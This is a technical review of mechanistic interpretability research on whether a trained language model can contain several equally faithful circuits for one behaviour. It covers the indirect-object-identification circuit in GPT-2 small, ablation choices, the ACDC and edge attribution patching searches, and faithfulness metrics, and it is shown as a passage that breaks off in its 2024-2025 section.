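# Evidence that a trained network can contain several different, equally faithful circuits

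## What a circuit is, and what would show that a network has two

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by analysing its internal calculations. It usually produces a circuit, which is a small part of the network that researchers offer as the explanation of one behaviour, such as copying a name or comparing two dates. Since 2022, researchers have published circuits for a fair number of behaviours in language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text), at first by hand and later with automated searches. They tend to refer to each circuit in the singular, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out with examples like "the induction circuit". This wording implies that a network has only one such part for a given behaviour, and that a good enough search would find it.

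The assumption may be false, since a network might contain several parts that each reproduce the behaviour equally well. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation meets the accepted criteria. Finding out whether trained networks are like this requires experiments, and interpreting the results requires being clear about what a circuit is, what tests it has to pass, and when two circuits are really different rather than the same circuit with different inessential details.

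### Drawing a network as a graph

The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), for example one with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output neuron does much the same with the three hidden values. The network's computational graph has a node for every input and every neuron, and an edge wherever one node's value enters the calculation of another. Here that gives six nodes and nine edges. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to select from nine edges, which a computer can check one by one.

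Language models are transformers, and a transformer needs a slightly different drawing. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists start off the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP block, which works on each position separately. None of them overwrites the stream. Each computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the step through layer i, leaving out some rescaling, as

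x(i+1) = x(i) + Σₕ Δₕ(x(i)) + Δ_mlp(x_mid(i))

Here x(i) is the stream that enters the layer, Δₕ is what head h adds to it, and x_mid(i), the input to the MLP block, is the stream after the heads' additions.

Since the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the contribution of every component in earlier layers as a separate term. The graph therefore has an edge from every component to every component in a later layer. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have run most of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers usually give each head three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies from there). Counting this way gives 32,491 edges, in line with the 32,000 reported in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues,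 2023). That makes 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs, too many to check, so every claim about circuits in a language model rests on a search of a tiny fraction of them.

Researchers also choose how to represent the network as a graph. The nodes can be whole attention heads, heads at particular token positions, or single neurons. Two circuits that are identical in a coarse graph may differ in a finer one, so a measure of their overlap can't be interpreted without knowing which graph was used.

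### One sentence and its corrupted twin

Most of the language-model experiments share a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named it indirect object identification, or IOI, and found a circuit for it by hand. A typical prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

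The corrupted twin changes a single word:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

Now the answer is "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this corruption, which is useful because it keeps nearly everything else fixed, including the grammar, the setting and the two names on offer. Any difference inside the network between the two prompts therefore has to do with which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues changed more, using three unrelated names (Alice and Bob go to the store, Charlie gives the drink) so that no right answer remains.

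The choice of twin determines what an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) go through the options for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, replacing the names but keeping the pattern of repetition shows where the model holds the identity of the names. A head that only registers the position of the repeated name will not show up, because that position has not changed.

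### Switching off the rest

To test whether a subgraph can do the task, researchers replace the values computed outside it with substitutes. They can't simply delete those values, because later components need numbers as input. This replacement is called ablation, and researchers use three kinds of substitute.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest method to carry out but the hardest to justify, because the component may never output zero on its own. Wang and colleagues add that later components might rely on the average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing also removes. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences, in their case the ones with three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences have in common and removes what varies between them. Resample ablation, also known as interchange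 ablation, replaces the output with the component's output on a single other input, such as the corrupted twin. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because they argue that zeros and averages can both push a model into states that no real input produces.

These replacements can give opposite results for the same parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons their values from *other* capital questions, the preference did not change. Their values were nearly constant across questions, with a median size of 2.53 and a median departure from the average of 0.12. The model depended on that constant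 value, but on these questions there was no sign that the neurons held information about particular capitals. This is one small model and a couple of dozen questions at most, but it is enough to show that the claim "these parts matter" is incomplete unless it says what replaced them.

Activation patching applies the resampling idea to one component at a time, in three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its internal values. In the corrupted run, the model processes the twin and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the twin again, but with one component's value taken from the clean run. If the answer shifts back from "John" towards "Mary", that component carries enough information to restore the behaviour. The researcher can also put a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks.

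Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run answer different questions. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that responds if A *or* B is active. Corrupting A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still works, so a researcher who only looks for breakage would miss both. Yet restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If C needs A *and* B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A network with several routes to one answer would resemble the "or" case, where knocking out one part at a time is least informative.

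Testing a whole circuit means patching everything outside it at once. The automated searches start from single edges. ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one after another. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once.

### What it takes to pass

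Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "John" 10%, and all other words combined 30%. Ablating everything outside some subgraph changes these probabilities to 30%, 25% and 45%. Does the subgraph have the same behaviour as the full model?

By task accuracy it is, since "Mary" still beats "John". The logit difference gives a less comfortable answer. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a word before it converts scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here it falls from 1.79 to 0.18, so nearly all of the model's preference has gone. (The average for GPT-2 small on IOI is 3.56.) Now take another subgraph that yields 30%, 5% and 65%. "Mary" is still six times as likely as "John", so the logit difference has not changed at all, but a good part of the probability has moved to other words.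 To catch that one needs the KL divergence, which compares the full model's distribution P with the subgraph's distribution Q over every word y:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is about 0.25 if the probabilities of the other words stay in the same proportion to one another.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches the full model on whichever of these measures a researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues write F for the average logit difference and score a circuit C of a model M by |F(M) − F(C)|, which penalizes a circuit for exceeding the model's logit difference as well as for falling below it. Chen and colleagues use a one-sided rule in their theory, under which a circuit passes if its accuracy is at most some small ε below the model's. More subgraphs will pass an accuracy test than a test on the full distribution,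 so the number of "equally faithful circuits" in a network depends partly on the measure used.

Faithfulness does not exhaust what people want from an explanation. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and joins their results with an "or". Either one is perfectly faithful. But an account that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of what the model uses. Their completeness criterion is meant to catch this. For every set K of parts of the circuit C, removing K should do the same to the circuit as to the whole model:

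|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small

Take C₁ as the circuit and let K be all of it. Nothing remains of the circuit, whereas the model carries on with C₂, so C₁ fails. Only the union of the two passes. (A cheaper and weaker check sets K to the whole circuit and stops there: does the model fail without it?)

Minimality, by contrast, counts against the union of C₁ and C₂. In its plain sense, it requires that removing any part of the circuit hurts performance. The union fails this test because C₂ can compensate for the loss of any part of C₁. Wang and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that removing a part hurts performance after some other set of parts has already been removed. Each part of C₁ meets this definition because it becomes necessary once C₂ is removed.

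The imaginary model has two circuits if the standard is faithfulness plus plain minimality, but only one, with a spare inside, if the standard is completeness. I don't think there is a deeper fact about which count is right. The experiments mostly use the first standard, partly because fully testing completeness requires checking exponentially many sets K, which Wang and colleagues could only sample. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, with no claim that it is the smallest.

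### Measuring overlap

To say how far two circuits differ, researchers mostly use intersection over union, or IoU. For circuits with edge sets A and B,

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the edges in both divided by the edges in either. If A consists of edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B of edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two edges out of six, and the IoU is 0.33. It would be 1 for identical circuits and 0 for disjoint ones. The figure runs lower than intuition suggests: these two have half their edges in common.

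A low IoU needs a baseline. If one draws a edges and b edges at random from N candidates, the expected number of shared edges is ab/N, and the expected IoU is close to

(ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

Chen and colleagues report a pair of IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, would share about 46 edges, for an IoU of 1.9%. This chance baseline is far higher in small networks, where circuits keep a larger share of the edges. Two random halves of any graph, for example, have an expected IoU of about a third. The baseline is crude because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and a random set of edges usually doesn't.

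IoU also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If a circuit of 1,000 edges contains all 100 edges of a smaller one, their IoU is only 0.1.

### The padding problem

Adding an idle edge, one that carries nothing useful, to a faithful circuit produces a different subgraph that is just as faithful. There are therefore as many "alternative circuits" of this kind as there are combinations of idle edges. Even circuits with low overlap may differ only in their idle edges. If two copies of the same 100-edge circuit are each given 400 idle edges, with no idle edge in common, their IoU drops to 100/900, or 11%.

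Idle edges are easy to spot because each can be removed on its own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with padding that is harder to spot. The network has six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Node v₁ passes on x₂. Nodes v₂ and v₃ both pass on x₁. Nodes v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Node v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x₂ because pairs of equal values cancel.

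Removing a node here means setting it to 0. Of the 64 possible selections of nodes, 16 give the right output on every input. Half of those differ from the other half only by including the idle node v₆, so ignoring it leaves eight. Three of the eight consist of v₁ plus one or both of the cancelling pairs. One of these, {v₁, v₂, v₃}, survives a check that removes one node at a time, because removing only v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it. Removing both leaves a circuit that still works. A search that prunes one node at a time can therefore stop at a circuit even though two of its three nodes are unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The test here is not monotonic, because {v₁} passes but adding v₂ makes it fail.

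Five circuits remain in which no part or group of parts can be dropped: v₁ alone, and four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Padding therefore doesn't explain why there are several. However, not all five compute x₂ in different ways. The pair {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, then combines them so that x₁ cancels, which is a different calculation from v₁ simply passing x₂ along. But {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} do the same calculation on duplicate parts, even though they also share no nodes and so have an IoU of 0.

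### Three claims

Evidence that a network has two circuits for one behaviour should show two subgraphs of comparable size that pass the same test and differ in more than unneeded components. The sizes have to be comparable because the whole network is always a faithful circuit of itself. The test also has to be reasonably strict. Among his 12 near-constant neurons, Yavuz found between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question that produced half of the group's effect, but the neurons' effects added up, so any combination with a large enough total effect would pass.

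Even evidence that meets all this leaves room for three claims, which people often run together:

- Searches return different subgraphs.
- Those subgraphs are equally faithful.
- Those subgraphs compute the answer in different ways.

Comparing edge lists is enough to show that two subgraphs differ, but an unstable search could produce that difference on its own. Showing that the circuits are equally faithful requires running both on the same prompts, with the same ablation and the same measure. The choice of ablation matters a good deal. In some of the 2026 work, circuits called sheaves must perform the task with everything else set to zero. Showing that the circuits compute differently requires evidence about what their parts do. Makou and colleagues complain that researchers commonly infer different computation from structure alone. They propose, among other remedies, a transfer test, in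 which a circuit found on one kind of input has to run on another. If the edges unique to that circuit help just as much on the new inputs, they are poor evidence of a computation specialised to the old ones.

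## 2022 to 2023: a hand-found circuit becomes the yardstick for automated searches

Much of the later argument goes back to one circuit, which Wang and colleagues worked out by hand for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Researchers then judged automated searches by how well they recovered it. The original paper already reports backup components that become active when others are damaged, and a circuit half the size that scores better on the main test.

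### How the 26 heads came to light

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple recipe is enough. Collect the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
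|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look from the second "John" back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by looking at the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy it to the output |
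| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little until the name movers stop working |

They found most of these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes one head and lets the change spread through everything downstream, so a head can look important only because it feeds another. Path patching measures the direct route from a head h to a chosen receiver:

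1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's output in both.
2. Run the original sentence again with h set to its value from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence a last time with the recorded input at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and see how far the logit difference falls.

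Three heads stood out when the receiver was the model's final output: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). These heads, called name movers, put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's weights alone and looked for the same name among the five highest-scoring words. It appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

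The next receiver was the query input of the name movers, which determines where they attend. This turned up the four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here John). They carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues inverted or scrambled the signals separately and found that the resulting logit difference was close to

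2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the two. With both signals inverted, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is evidence about what the heads compute, which a list of edges can't supply.

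The account also implies that a second mention of Mary should cause errors, since the model is supposed to work by spotting repetition. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

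The circuit is a partial account of how the model does the task, since the search covered only attention heads and left every MLP block running. Knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 *raised* the logit difference, the opposite of what one would expect from heads in a circuit for this task. These negative name movers attend to names and lower the scores of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge, because confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. Such heads complicate any search for components that help with the task.

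### Spare heads and the Hydra effect

Since each class had several members, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they knocked out all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Path patching on the damaged model showed why. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now producing the answer, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, had even started to help. Wang and colleagues took the eight strongest of the newly active heads that didn't already belong to another class, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

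They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, which would reward having spares. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout and found compensation there too. So dropout may contribute in GPT-2 small, but a model can develop spares without it.

Their experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance over 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also spoils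 the input to later layers.

The difference came from later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the top answer, also suppressed it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues call the first response the Hydra effect. The mix changed with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks' weaker suppression, which doesn't replace the ablated layer's contribution. They also ablated whole layers, so the result doesn't show individual heads replacing one another as in GPT-2 small.

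Are the backups a second circuit? A toy model from the same paper helps here. Let u be the right answer, let a main part output x = u, and let the network's output be

y = x + f(x, u), with f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

In a normal run, x supplies the answer and f supplies nothing. If a researcher sets x to zero, f becomes active and supplies the same answer. Keeping x and ablating f gives u, and so does keeping f and ablating x, so two disjoint circuits pass the usual faithfulness test perfectly. Only x contributes anything in the intact network, because f becomes active only when the test ablates x.

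In the imaginary model of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, both circuits run on every input. Showing that a backup is a second circuit in normal use requires evidence from an undamaged run, such as a sizeable direct effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small mostly lack such evidence, but they make small contributions before the knockout, so the distinction between a backup and a second circuit isn't perfectly sharp.

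### Good marks, and a smaller circuit with better ones

When all components except the 26 heads and the MLP blocks were mean-ablated, the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance, with an average logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56.

Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then searched greedily for sets to remove, at each step adding the head that most widened the gap between circuit and model. Some of the resulting sets opened a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

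The circuit passed their weaker form of minimality: once suitable other heads were removed, removing any given head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This rules out heads with no effect, but gives little information about the weakest ones.

They also scored a 13-head baseline, which they call naïve, that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut members of the duplicate token and induction classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. So by late 2022 there were already two circuits of quite different size for this task, and the smaller one scored better on faithfulness. They still preferred the larger one because it held up better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although both failed about equally badly under the greedy search. The larger circuit contains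 the smaller, so the two aren't rival mechanisms. But the preference for the larger one shows that the choice of "the" IOI circuit was never based on the faithfulness score.

### ACDC: one edge at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of labour, and Conmy and colleagues set out to automate the part that consists of repeated patching. Their algorithm, ACDC, takes a computational graph G, a set of prompts with corrupted twins, and a threshold τ. It starts with a subgraph H equal to the whole of G and then goes through these steps:

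1. Order the nodes from output to input and take the first one.
2. Pick an edge that enters this node and temporarily remove it, which means that the edge now carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced subgraph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ compared with the current H, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
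5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.10. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.19. Because the threshold applies to each removal separately, many small increases can add up. The search also never reconsiders a removed edge, even if later removals would have made it important.

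Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on IOI with 50 sentences from a single template. At a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the original 26. The negative name movers appeared only at a much lower threshold (0.00398), in a subgraph of 443 edges that also included heads outside the hand-found circuit. When they replaced KL divergence with the logit difference, no threshold recovered the negative heads. This makes sense, since removing a head that works against the correct answer increases the logit difference.

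### EAP: one gradient for every edge

ACDC has to run the model about once per edge, which for GPT-2 small means over 30,000 times. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let L be a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and let e be the value that an edge carries. Syed and colleagues approximate the effect of corrupting that edge by

|L(edge corrupted) − L(clean)| ≈ |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|

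with the gradient ∂L/∂e taken in the clean run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, in other words slope times distance. If corruption moves an edge from 2 to 0.5 and the slope there is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.6. Real edges carry long lists of numbers, and the formula adds up the products.

Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values. One backward pass supplies all the gradients, because the edges into a component are summed and therefore share a gradient. EAP then averages each edge's scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k, where k is chosen by the user.

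KL divergence doesn't work as the measure here because it is at its minimum, zero, in the intact model. Its gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own measure, such as the logit difference for IOI.

### Two edges that can replace each other

Neither method deals well with redundancy. Take an output that depends on two edges, a and b, through

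y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

On the clean prompt both edges carry 1, and on the corrupted prompt both carry 0. The output is 1 if at least one edge carries 1, so the two edges act as inputs to an OR gate.

Suppose y is 1 when either a or b is 1, and both start at 1. If ACDC tests the edge from a first, it sets a to 0, finds that y is still 1, and removes the edge. It then tests the edge from b. With both inputs at 0, y drops to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. If it had tested b first, it would have kept the edge from a instead, so the finished circuit contains only the edge tested last.

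EAP fails differently, by giving both edges a score of zero. At a = b = 1 the expression inside the maximum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so a slight change in either edge doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are zero. Any irrelevant edge with a faint effect would rank higher. Better estimates of single-edge effects wouldn't help, because the true effect of corrupting a or b alone is also zero. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path from the corrupted to the clean input, which gives each edge a score of one half if both rise together from 0 to 1.

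Conmy and colleagues built such an "or" into a one-layer transformer. ACDC found one of the two inputs. They also ran two older pruning methods on the same model. Subnetwork Probing, which learns an on/off mask by gradient descent, found one input plus some unnecessary nodes. HISP, which ranks heads by a gradient score, found neither input.

The same logic applies to the backup heads. By default, ACDC works from later layers to earlier ones and, within each layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower. It therefore reaches six of the eight backups while all three name movers are still working and the backups hardly matter. This should bias the resulting circuit towards the name movers. Researchers later tested how much such choices of order change the circuit.

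### Marking the searches against the answer key

To compare methods, Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, with the edges in a hand-found circuit as positives and all other edges as negatives. A method's true-positive rate is the share of the hand-found edges it recovers, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other edges it includes. Plotting one against the other over a range of thresholds gives a ROC curve. The area under it (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for a random ranking.

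Besides IOI they used two tasks with hand-found circuits. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In Docstring, a four-layer model without MLP blocks predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. These are the areas for recovering edges:

| Task | Measure and ablation | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
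| IOI | KL, corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference, corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| IOI | KL, zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | KL, corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference, corrupted prompt | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Greater-Than | KL, zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | KL, corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
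| Docstring | Logit difference, corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Docstring | KL, zeros | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks under its preferred settings. On IOI, changing the measure or the type of ablation puts it behind HISP, a much cruder method, so the ranking of the methods depends partly on the settings.

Its best-known success was on Greater-Than, where one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so the run recovered about a quarter of it.

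Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the same three tasks. It had the largest area on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence was ahead on the other. EAP had the largest average area across the tasks and needed a tiny fraction of the computation. On Docstring they added a third method, repeated activation patching, which keeps EAP's top-k rule but ranks edges by their measured effects instead of the estimates. This was practical because the Docstring model has only 1,377 edges, but it required too much computation on GPT-2 small.

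The estimates matched the measured effects poorly. Across the Docstring edges, R² was 0.27, so a straight line fitted to the estimates explains about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as they should have been. The worst cases that Syed and colleagues examined involved edges from the embeddings, where the effect of corruption levels off, so a straight-line extrapolation overshoots.

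EAP, a poor approximation to patching, was better than ACDC, which does real patching, at recovering circuits that humans had found largely through patching. Syed and colleagues call this surprising. The ranking of edges may stay accurate despite large errors in individual scores, or EAP may be good at finding the parts of a circuit that people also find first. On IOI, edges from name movers and negative name movers had scores clearly on one side of zero, while scores for the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. The ROC curves can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only agreement with the hand-found circuits.

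### Different corruptions, different heads

Zhang and Nanda studied how much the choice of corruption and measure affects activation patching. They took 500 IOI sentences and corrupted the second "John", either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's.

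The same analysis gave different lists of heads depending on how the sentences were corrupted. With probability as the measure, the name swap detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two negative heads. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and both negative heads. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues report that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in practice. On clean sentences the name movers put 58% of their attention on "Mary", but under noise they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

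The probability metric missed negative head 11.10 because probabilities cannot fall below zero. After the name swap, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and it detected both negative heads.

The results also depended on which words they corrupted. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", nearly every combination of corruption and measure detected all three name movers. These results conflict little with the earlier ones, because changing the first two names traces the names themselves rather than the choice between them.

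Every head that the main experiment detected was in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which supports that circuit. Zhang and Nanda describe the circuit's undetected heads as misses, and conclude that finding the full circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection. Their interpretation assumes that the circuit's 26 heads are the complete list.

### An answer key with only one answer

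The ROC comparisons make the same assumption, so they can only count a second circuit as a mistake. Suppose a graph of 1,000 edges contains two separate circuits of 50 edges, each able to do the task perfectly. If researchers find one by hand and a search returns the other, the search's true-positive rate is 0% and its false-positive rate is 50 out of 950, or about 5%. A random choice of 50 edges would score better on average.

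Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, and Syed and colleagues say that such flaws add noise to the measurement. Both caveats concern errors in identifying a single correct circuit, rather than the possibility that several circuits are correct.

The reference circuit was also partly a reconstruction. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads and the links between classes, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections to the MLP blocks. This gave the 1,041 edges that count as correct for IOI. The resulting circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same sentences.

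Docstring is the more telling case, because Conmy and colleagues scored the key and several ACDC circuits on the same measures:

| Subgraph | Edges | KL divergence from model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

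The hand-found circuit has a negative logit difference, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's 98-edge circuit favors the correct name and is closer to the model on both measures, although it is also larger, which makes the comparison less than fair. ROC scoring still counts at least 61 of its 98 edges as errors, because the hand-found circuit has only 37. ACDC's area of 0.982 under the ROC curve on this task means that it is very good at recovering the hand-found circuit, even though that circuit does the task badly. The 2023 curves measure only recovery of a reference circuit, not faithfulness to the model.

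For two tasks, the correct circuit was known for certain because a program called tracr had compiled tiny transformers from known algorithms, one to reverse lists and one to compute proportions. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. With corrupted inputs, its areas under the curve were 0.200 and 0.679. The choice of ablation therefore decided whether the search found the correct circuit, even when that circuit was certain. Both graphs are very small, with 15 and 10 edges, and a human-written program may not have the redundancy of a trained network.

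Researchers still use the IOI circuit as a reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because new findings can be compared with the existing circuit work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues made a more modest claim about IOI, since their main run missed the negative heads and the run that found them also included many heads outside the hand-found circuit.

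They made one comparison without using a known circuit as the answer key. On induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, they plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges. ACDC did slightly better for circuits with more than 20 edges. As a control, they repeated the search in a network with shuffled weights, which could no longer do the task, so a sound method should find no circuit there. HISP and Subnetwork Probing with zero ablation still lowered the divergence, and Subnetwork Probing with corrupted inputs did so to some extent. A search with enough freedom can therefore improve its faithfulness score even in a network that has no circuit for the task.

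## 2024 to 2025: faithfulness scores turn out to depend on how the circuit is tested

A search can recover most of a hand-found circuit and still return a circuit that does the task badly, so from 2024 researchers put more weight on faithfulness itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared how seven earlier papers tested faithfulness and found that no two used the same method. If those differences affect the score, faithfulness scores from different papers can't be compared.

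### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues break a test down into six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads and MLP blocks, heads split into query, key and value, single neurons, or finer features |
| Component | Nodes, single edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another input |
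| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupted values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The last two choices are easy to confuse. A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's own parts. In the second test, the restored signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit, so those edges can contribute to the result. In the first, the clean signal can only travel through the circuit.

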